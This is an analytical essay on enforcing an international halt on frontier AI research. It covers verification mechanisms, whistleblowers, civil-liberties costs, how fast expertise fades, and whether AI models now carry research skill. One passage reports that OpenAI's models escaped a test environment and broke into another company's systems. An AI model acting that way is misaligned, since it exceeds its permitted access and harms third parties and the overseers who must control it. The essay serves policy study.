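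Article X adds inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections of this kind a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a comparable inspection, although no member has ever demanded one.

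### Which checks look most useful

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research. Eight are for finding covert projects. Twelve are for monitoring declared organisations, which admit they could do restricted research and accept supervision. The other eight concern the use of chips and the spread of models and methods. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits.

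Whistleblowers would be the first check on covert projects. The model for rewarding them is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Article X would forbid retaliation, cancel any contract that stopped someone from reporting, and oblige member states to offer asylum to informants and their families.

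A secret government project would not pay a fine that could fund rewards for informants, so the coalition would need its own fund. Asylum would help only informants who can leave their country. If a government required the families of AI researchers to get permission for foreign trips, as China reportedly now does for some, an informant might have to leave their family behind.

A simple calculation suggests that whistleblowers would threaten large projects much more than small ones. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project with 200 such people would have about an 87% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with 20 would have about an 18% chance. Real colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions to report are not independent, and these figures are probably too high for a state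 project.

Scher ranks intelligence gathering after whistleblowers, followed by interviews and then international search warrants, which a judge accepted by the host country might approve. Polygraph tests rank lower. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take them, although scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

For declared organisations, Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and flag anything that looked like restricted research. It could report only that finding, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Companies would find this easier to accept than a human auditor who might learn their secrets. The inspectors would have to confirm that the review covered everything it should, and that the AI system was competent and could not be manipulated. Scher treats these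 as unsolved problems.

Embedded auditors rank second. The list then continues with several checks that depend on paperwork:

- Under pre-registration, researchers would submit their plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, and it would make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since a researcher who skipped registration could not plead confusion. Hospitals and drug companies already submit studies on people for approval, but nobody can reliably predict what an experiment will discover.
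- Pre-publication review would catch some of those surprises later, when the results exist but the public has not seen them. It resembles the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers, except that high-risk researchers would have to take part. Colleagues would often know the result by then.
- For compliance attestations, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no restricted research was under way. This is cheap, and a false signature could carry a criminal penalty, as it does for executives who certify company accounts. Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

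These checks suit a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has a name, an office and lawful business to protect. Independent academics and hobbyists would be harder to supervise, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

### Why a secret state project is the hardest case

A government that breaks the agreement can use its security services to protect the project, pay its scientists more than any stipend, and promise them immunity from prosecution at home. Most of the measures above depend on the help of a government, which in this case is the violator. The domestic agency created by Article IX would be part of the same state.

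The project would also leave few physical traces. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and Scher notes that research needs relatively few of them. The paper therefore calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but concede that a small team exploring a different approach to AI might need only common hardware.

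In the seminar talk, Scher said such projects might begin if the American and Chinese governments knew that an international body would soon collect or monitor their chips. Each might secretly set some aside and assign a few top scientists to use them. It would be hard to verify internationally that neither had done so. Scher called verifying research limits one of the plan's "weak points" and described the proposed checks as a "kitchen sink approach".

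All the checks on people also depend on people doing the research. If AI models can do it instead, a secret project needs fewer experts who might reveal it, and inspectors have to monitor what the models are doing.

### The civil liberties objection

Under Article IX, governments would interview and track researchers because of their knowledge, whereas governments normally investigate people because of something they may have done. Much of the researchers' knowledge came from lawful work before the halt. Article IX contains no procedure for a researcher to challenge the monitoring and sets no date for it to stop, so someone who trained language models at 25 could still be answering inspectors' questions at 55.

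Scher accepts that bad actors could use the mechanisms for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research or for spying on people more than necessary. China's new exit rules show how this might happen. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the underlying offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reported that the change had alarmed ordinary citizens as well as foreign businesses, although the technology provisions seem to apply to few of them.

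Supporters propose several safeguards. Governments could begin with the least intrusive measures, such as whistleblower channels. Automated systems could read code and records and involve a human only when they found a likely violation. The researcher's own government could supervise interviews, and inspectors would share only what was needed to judge compliance. Scher and colleagues also want narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries.

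Some safeguards for researchers would help more than others. Automated review protects researchers from having a stranger read everything they write, provided that false alarms are rare. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of 70,000 researchers each year, officials would investigate 700 innocent people annually, or 21,000 cases over thirty years. Supervision by the home government protects researchers from foreign interrogators, but those who want to expose that government would find it hard to speak freely.

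The draft's promise of confidentiality also conflicts with its requirement to share information. Article IX would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, and Article X would protect the identities of informants. Yet Article X also requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives that bears on compliance, unfiltered. Notes from an interview with an American researcher would therefore go to the Chinese government. So would a Chinese informant's report about a Chinese project, which might contain enough detail to identify the informant even without a name. Negotiators could fix this by letting the technical body withhold identifying details from the government concerned, but both governments would have to give up some of their access.

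On freedom of movement, Scher replies that the United States already works hard to stop members of its armed forces and intelligence services from defecting, and could apply similar methods to AI researchers. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because intelligence officers accept restrictions when they take the job, whereas a halt would impose them on people who had chosen careers at universities and private companies. Offering researchers a stipend or a licence in return for accepting limits could restore some of that choice. Restricting those who refused both would need a different legal basis, and the fairest would probably be a specific suspicion that a court could examine.

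### Would researchers go along with it?

A halt would be much easier to enforce if researchers agreed with it, as molecular biologists largely did with their moratorium in the 1970s. The best recent evidence of their views is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. It warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

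*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the public list of signatories from that day. The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed, as had Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are some of the people whose cooperation a halt would need most.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A frightening incident can evidently make people in the industry more willing to slow down, though nobody knows for how long.

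But the letter does not support a halt. As The Decoder points out, the signatories ask for the ability to brake if that becomes necessary, and they disagree among themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei, who rejected a pause in his November essay, also signed the letter.

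The letter's signatories include recruiters, salespeople and programme managers as well as researchers. The 330 from OpenAI were only about 7% of its roughly 4,500 employees, though some colleagues who did not sign may have agreed with the letter. Of all the signatories, 267 withheld their names from the public list. All but 18 came from the four American companies, so the letter is almost no evidence of what researchers in China think.

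The signatories seem to share a reluctance to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies wanted rules that bound everyone at once. An enforced agreement would remove that objection, but many employees would still have a financial one, because they own shares whose value depends on continued development. A stipend based on salary alone would leave them much poorer than they expected to be.

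## Does expertise fade when nobody practises it?

If researchers' skills faded in less than thirty years, governments would not have to watch and pay them for that long. Most of today's experts will have retired by the end of that period, and people lose skills they never use. For a halt, the key measure is how long a government that later broke the agreement would need to recover those skills, because inspectors would have that much longer to notice the breach.

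### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, which many strategists believe is impossible. They argued that written instructions are not enough to build a bomb, and that if all design and production stopped for long enough, "say, two generations", nobody would be left to teach what the instructions leave out. A government could still rebuild the weapons, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying old drawings and parts.

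The evidence reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) begins with the Manhattan Project. Physicists had the basic idea of the bomb when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and Eugene Wigner thought building one would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

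Decades after the first atomic bombs, nuclear weapons designers still depended on knowledge they could not write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but no program covered all the relevant physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if a bomb's explosive force came within 25% of it, and they needed judgement to decide which results to trust. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. Interviewees estimated that a new designer took five years to become useful and about ten to train fully, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

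The spread of the atomic bomb also suggests that copying it was hard. Britain had the most help. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to test a bomb, longer than the original project. Explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The Soviet team had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description but no one who had worked at Los Alamos. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to design the weapon and eventually needed many times that number. France took about five years and China about nine, apparently without copying anyone's design.

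These timings are weak evidence about design skill, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their judgement, since many wanted to keep testing bombs, though MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the few who favoured a test ban also thought judgement mattered. The step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb seems to have required less tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made it faster than the United States had.

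MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons why rebuilding might be easier than they suggest. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, related industries would preserve some of the skills, and a crude bomb might need much less skill than a modern warhead. All three apply to machine learning. Nobody will forget that large models work, and lawful AI projects would keep many researchers in practice. A violator with enough chips could also run training too wasteful for any company to pay for today.

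From the mid-1970s, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme collected published research, computer programs for weapons design and specialised equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no finished bomb design, and one of the main reasons was a shortage of skilled staff. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled its reactor and forced it to rely on uranium separation, which is harder. Purchased software would help a machine learning project more, because a training program produces the model itself, whereas Iraq's programs could only help to design a bomb that engineers still had to make.

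MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a secret programme and may give intelligence agencies time to find it. Supporters of a halt could make the same argument about machine learning if the delay there is long enough to matter.

### What happened after nuclear testing stopped

When the United States ended nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories could see how much skill would survive without it. They have since maintained the warheads through stockpile stewardship, a programme that replaces tests with computer simulations and smaller experiments. The programme cost several billion dollars a year in roughly its first decade.

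*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by the anthropologist Laura McNamara, draws on six years of research at Los Alamos. Weapons staff there joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. A senior engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada test site might be unable to carry out a test, and asked McNamara, "how do you save a dying culture?" But nearly fifteen years after the last test, McNamara found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the weapons' reliability, and the laboratories were planning a new warhead that they intended to certify without testing.

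McNamara attributes this resilience to a community that still had a shared identity and a purpose the country valued. A halt would remove both from people who train frontier models, and might make their old work a crime. The nuclear laboratories therefore probably kept more of their skill than a banned field would.

Continued trust in the weapons also does not prove that younger designers are as able as their predecessors. During an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, some senior staff left and those who stayed grew more confident in their computer programs. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the programs had badly underestimated how much ageing affected many of the weapons.

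The end of nuclear testing also changed how weapons designers learned. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the Livermore laboratory, that perhaps one in twenty proposals reached a test. Colleagues criticised the proposals so fiercely that some designers wept. Younger staff learned what their seniors would accept, then found out from a test whether everyone had been right. In a later essay on three generations of weapons scientists, Gusterson described training without tests as having diminishing returns, with people refining ever more elaborate simulations.

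Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, agreed in a 2007 reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the laboratories had lost some skill after fifteen years without tests. But Sims argued that the skill had always been spread over many specialities, not held only by a few designers. Sims added that the new methods of stewardship had created new skills, and that a fresh design project had restored working relations between groups that had drifted apart.

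Sims's reply matters for a halt because frontier AI development also draws on many specialities, including data preparation, networking and the maintenance of large clusters. Much of this work would remain legal in other industries. A halt would mainly break up the teams that combine these specialities, and a government could restore some of that cooperation by starting a secret project.

Machine learning under the draft treaty would be much like stewardship, because nobody could carry out the largest runs. Researchers would have to predict what a larger model would do from scaling laws, with no large run to check their predictions against. After thirty years they might trust these predictions too much, as weapons designers trusted their programs too much in 1961. That could ruin a violator's first large run, and it could also lead inspectors to misjudge how capable a hidden model might be.

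### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The best-known case of lost weapons skill concerns Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, later needed more to refurbish the W76.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA knew beforehand that it lacked the "knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank. It had kept few records, and many of the experienced staff had retired. In March 2007 engineers developed a tentative process, but the material had problems in its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The agency made Fogbank a major priority that September and failed again, then found a workable process about a year later. By GAO's count, the NNSA spent $69 million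 on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

GAO blamed much of this on management. The NNSA had planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, managers did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the substitute came late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, concluded that the case showed terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because better managers could probably have avoided most of the delay, but they would have had much less to do if the old staff had still been there.

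According to a later article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, part of the difficulty was that the modern process cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity the finished material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect interviews with them would not have revealed it, and chemists had to find it by analysis.

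Old training code may contain similar accidents, such as a default setting or a quirk in how someone filtered the data. An exact copy of the code and data would preserve these even if nobody understood them. But engineers who rewrote the code for different chips might "correct" a quirk without realising that the model depended on it.

Fogbank also shows that lost expertise can be recovered. In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that it had resolved all the production problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency had lost the ability to make this one material over roughly two decades and recovered it with a few years of work. But it had a large budget and could work openly, and a secret AI project might have neither advantage.

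### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure the loss directly in factories, where they can count how much labour each product takes. They start from the learning curve, L = A × E^θ, where L is the labour needed for one unit, E is the number of units made so far, A is a constant and θ is a negative number that describes how fast people learn. In early studies of aircraft production, each doubling of E cut costs by about 20%. To allow for forgetting, researchers assume that E shrinks by some percentage each month, called the rate of knowledge depreciation, unless new production replaces it.

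The most famous estimates concern the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to a book by César Hidalgo that kingcnut cites in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

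Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found a much lower rate of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month.

Aircraft production gives a figure in between. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose. Lockheed had cut production and laid off workers during a slump in air travel, and it had to train new ones when orders recovered. In the version published in 2000, Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month.

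| Work | Study | Loss per month | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% | 86–97% |
| Liberty ships | Thompson | 0–6% | 0–52% |
| L-1011 airliners | Benkard | About 4% | About 39% |
| Architectural engineering | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | Almost none | Almost none |

The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things as learning. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, showed that much of the improvement at one large yard coincided with more equipment and worse quality, measured by the chance of a ship developing dangerous cracks. If a yard became faster by buying cranes or accepting poorer welds, experience explains less of the improvement, and estimates of how fast experience fades will also be wrong. The 2007 study controlled for changes in what the yards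 were building, which can otherwise look like forgetting.

Staff turnover probably explains some of the rest. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and under its union agreement one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs. Benkard notes that a company can "forget" in this way even if none of its workers forgets anything. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) studied ambulance companies and tried to separate the effect of staff leaving from the decay of individual skill. It found that skill decay was sizeable too.

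The architectural engineers in the table are the most like machine learning researchers, because they design things and record their designs. Seven years of project data from one firm showed almost no loss of knowledge, but the firm stayed in business throughout. A halt would break up frontier AI teams, as the slump broke up Lockheed's workforce, and keep them apart for much longer.

None of these studies covers a complete stop of several decades, so their rates can't be extended that far with confidence. If the rates did stay constant, the differences between them would hardly matter, because even at 3% a month, less than one part in 50,000 of the original experience would be left after thirty years. Much of it would remain only if the rate were zero or very close to zero.

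A manufacturer that lost all its experience would only return to the start of the learning curve. Lockheed had no experience of building the L-1011 when it built the first one, and it still succeeded, although the work took six times as many hours as it did later. If a forgotten AI project were similar, work that once took 200 people one year might take 1,200 people one year, or 200 people six years. That would be a serious burden for a secret project, because it would have to either recruit more people who might report it or stay hidden for longer.

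### Germany after Versailles

A government that wants to keep a forbidden skill can often find somewhere to practise it. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines after the First World War. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with secret support from the navy, set up an office in The Hague to design submarines for foreign navies, including those of Turkey, Finland and Spain. One built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new submarines. Germany commissioned the first in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let it have submarines again.

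Under a secret arrangement with the Soviet Union, German military pilots trained and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from 1925 to 1933. In Germany, civil airlines and gliding clubs kept many more people flying. When Germany announced its new air force in 1935, it had been without a lawful one for about fifteen years, but its pilots and engineers had never gone that long without practice.

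Article VIII of the draft treaty forbids governments to fund or host banned research abroad, but a government could break it, as Germany broke its own treaty. Evasion would be easier for a modern government in one respect, because its researchers could use chips in another country without leaving home, though they would still need a host that was outside the agreement or willing to cheat. The German submarines were also large and sat in foreign shipyards, whereas a small research group might have nothing that an inspector could see.

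Fading skill therefore gives little protection against a government that plans to cheat from the beginning. It gives more against one that complies for twenty years and then changes its mind, because it would have few experienced people left by then. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. A government would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions behind its weapons, and change how people think about them.

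### How quickly could people relearn machine learning?

Machine learning on today's scale is too new to have gone unpractised for decades, so any estimate must rely on comparisons with other kinds of work. Relearning a skill depends heavily on how often people can try again, and small machine learning experiments are quick. Lockheed took more than four years to reach its 112th plane, whereas a team with the permitted sixteen H100s could train 112 models the size of GPT-2 in under twelve weeks, or about twice as long if it used the chips at half their capacity. Each run would end with a score showing whether the latest change had helped, while a nuclear weapons designer might wait years for one comparable result.

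The team would also start with much more written knowledge than the Soviet or British bomb builders had. But the outsiders who reproduced GPT-2 and nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within months were already practising machine learning, so beginners starting after a long gap would probably take longer.

Engineers might first have to repair or rewrite code that nobody had run for decades. The treaty's limits on chip research would reduce this problem if they kept chips similar to today's.

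Very large training runs would be much harder to relearn. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware. A team with sixteen chips would learn little about such failures. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months at full use, or nearly eight at half, so a violator could make only one or two attempts a year. The companies' records would help a lot, but officials might have sealed or deleted them.

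If universities keep teaching the published methods, which Article VIII seems to allow, each new class will know how to train small models. If they stop, a government that wanted to restart would first have to train its researchers. At the nuclear laboratories, new designers needed about five years to become useful, even with experienced colleagues teaching them.

The guesses below are for a well-funded group of capable programmers thirty years into the halt. The group has published papers and code, but none of its members has worked on frontier models.

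| What the group wants to do | Main obstacle | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train small models by published methods | Old software | Weeks to a few months |
| Find better methods for small models | Judging which ideas are promising | One to two years |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | Faults and bad decisions that appear only at scale | Two to five years |

The last row is the least certain. The low end assumes that some engineers have run large clusters for lawful purposes, such as weather forecasting or serving existing models to customers. The high end assumes one or two failed runs. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The group would also need time to obtain the chips.

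A delay of two to five years would help by giving inspectors more time to look for the data centre, but they already have a fair chance of finding a project with 10,000 chips. They are much less likely to find a few people working on more efficient methods with legal hardware, and such a group might need only a year or two to become productive. Fading skill would therefore give inspectors the least help with the projects that are hardest to find.

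The fading of expertise could still justify easing the controls on individuals. If most researchers lose much of their advantage over a capable beginner after ten or fifteen years, governments have little reason to keep interviewing them for thirty. Governments could continue to monitor the few who had led very large training runs, whose experience would be harder to replace.

All these estimates assume that the beginners learn from papers, code and their own mistakes. They would need less time if an AI model could explain the methods to them or do the work.

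## Do AI models now hold the expertise themselves?

A beginner who took up machine learning thirty years into a halt could get help from AI models made before it began. These models can write training code, run experiments and explain both. The earlier cases had no equivalent. Khan's stolen designs were useless without engineers, and the people who knew how to make Fogbank retired. A model will be as skilled in 2056 as it is today if someone copies its weights to a fresh disk every few years and keeps suitable hardware. Its knowledge would end at its training date, but the field would have advanced very little during a halt.

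### What AI companies report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a new Claude model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

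OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

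OpenAI's account also suggests that models can replace some of the help that colleagues give one another. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. When a TEA laser failed, its builders had to telephone someone with a working one, whereas these researchers can increasingly ask an agent. However, agents inside OpenAI can work with the company's code and systems, which an outsider with a copy of the weights would not have.

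Both companies sell these models, so outside checks matter. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to Globaia, METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

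### Research on a single chip

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on one H100. A separate AI model wrote all the code, so programming skill would not affect the comparison. They also had 24 human experts work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

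They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled more slowly, about every fifteen months.

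The problems were easier to score than most real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that one H100 is far below the scale of frontier development. But the small scale makes the test more relevant to a halt, because violators could run experiments of that size. Forty hours on an H100 is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the level at which the draft treaty begins monitoring.

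Models can also save computing by thinking more between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it would otherwise have waited, it needed about 1.4x less computing for the same results, though the uncertainty interval included no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error the researchers thought possible. A group with few chips could therefore skip some experiments, although running the model takes chips too.

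*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave models more freedom. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in a small open model. Each copy repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the score.

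For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the models, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the models' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the models did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they did not need an expert to suggest an approach to these problems.

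Models have also become good at reproducing published work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. During a long halt, the same skill could help a beginner repair research code that nobody had run for decades.

### Where models are still weak

Models seem to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs that experienced researchers had rated. The best model agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance,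 although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models found the right general topics but rarely the concrete approaches researchers later used. Experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on their chance of success.

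Models are also worse than experts at judging whether a result is due to chance, as Jaffe and Sherburn found when they read records of the attempts. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to tell luck from progress.

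Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' solutions. Many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little time to invent one.

Anthropic argues that AI models' lack of original ideas may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gains to a couple of very good ideas, which would make invention much more important. But even by their account, small-scale improvements between 2012 and 2023 may have added up to nearly 100x, about as much as the treaty's thresholds could accommodate in thirty years. Models that only tune and combine known methods could therefore use up the treaty's margin.

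### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest results come from closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested three open-weight models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, but left these out of their trend because none was at the frontier when released.

If open models are six months behind and the trend of one doubling every three months holds, the best of them would have roughly a quarter of Opus 5.5's multiplier, or about 0.6x. They would need nearly twice as much computing as the best expert to reach the same result. Because the doubling time is uncertain, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.2x to 1x, and a different lag would change it further. Even a 0.2x model would be valuable to a group with no experts.

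Such a group could probably run a leading open model on legal hardware. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the weights of the largest open models need about one. Storing the weights less precisely can halve that, usually with a small loss of quality, which would leave eight chips free for experiments. Those eight could complete about 1,750 projects a year if each project took forty hours on one chip.

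### Can a model replace hands-on skill?

The best experiment on this question comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, but it is good evidence that having a knowledgeable adviser does not make a beginner competent in the laboratory.

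Computer work differs from biology lab work because the model can do the task itself. A biology novice has to carry out each step by hand, and may not notice a mistake that should be reported to the model. A model that trains another model can write the program, run it, read the error message and try again. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code. It achieved a multiplier of 0.80x, much the same as when a separate copy wrote the code. A novice with the same model would mainly have to supply the chips and choose the problem.

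The biology trial also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup was about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Hands-on skill would still matter for very large training runs, where people have to install thousands of chips and replace the ones that fail. The biology trial may be a better guide to that work than any programming test.

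### Can people safely keep using existing models?

The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models for their customers. In their notes on this provision, Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. The treaty's inspectors would therefore mainly check that nobody was training new models. Among other methods, Scher and colleagues propose connecting chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for training a large one. The slow cables would not stop a model from designing a better training method.

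The assumption that only people have this expertise is no longer true for the best closed models. They write most of the code at one leading company, and the best of them uses small amounts of computing more efficiently than experts do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more invasive.

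The effect of models' expertise on a halt depends on how many people break the rules. Scher guessed that criminal penalties would leave between 1% and 10% of today's research effort. If full effort made training 3x more efficient each year, which is the older rate, the remaining effort would make it about 1.4x to 27x more efficient over thirty years. If models also made the remaining researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, the gain with 1% of the effort left would rise from 1.4x to about 3.7x, which would be easily manageable under the treaty. With 10% left, it would rise from 27x to about 530,000x.

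The second figure is not a forecast, because it rests on the assumption that four times as much work produces four times as much progress, and violators would be short of chips for experiments. But it shows that a treaty that relied on keeping 90% of researchers out of the field could fail because of models that already exist.

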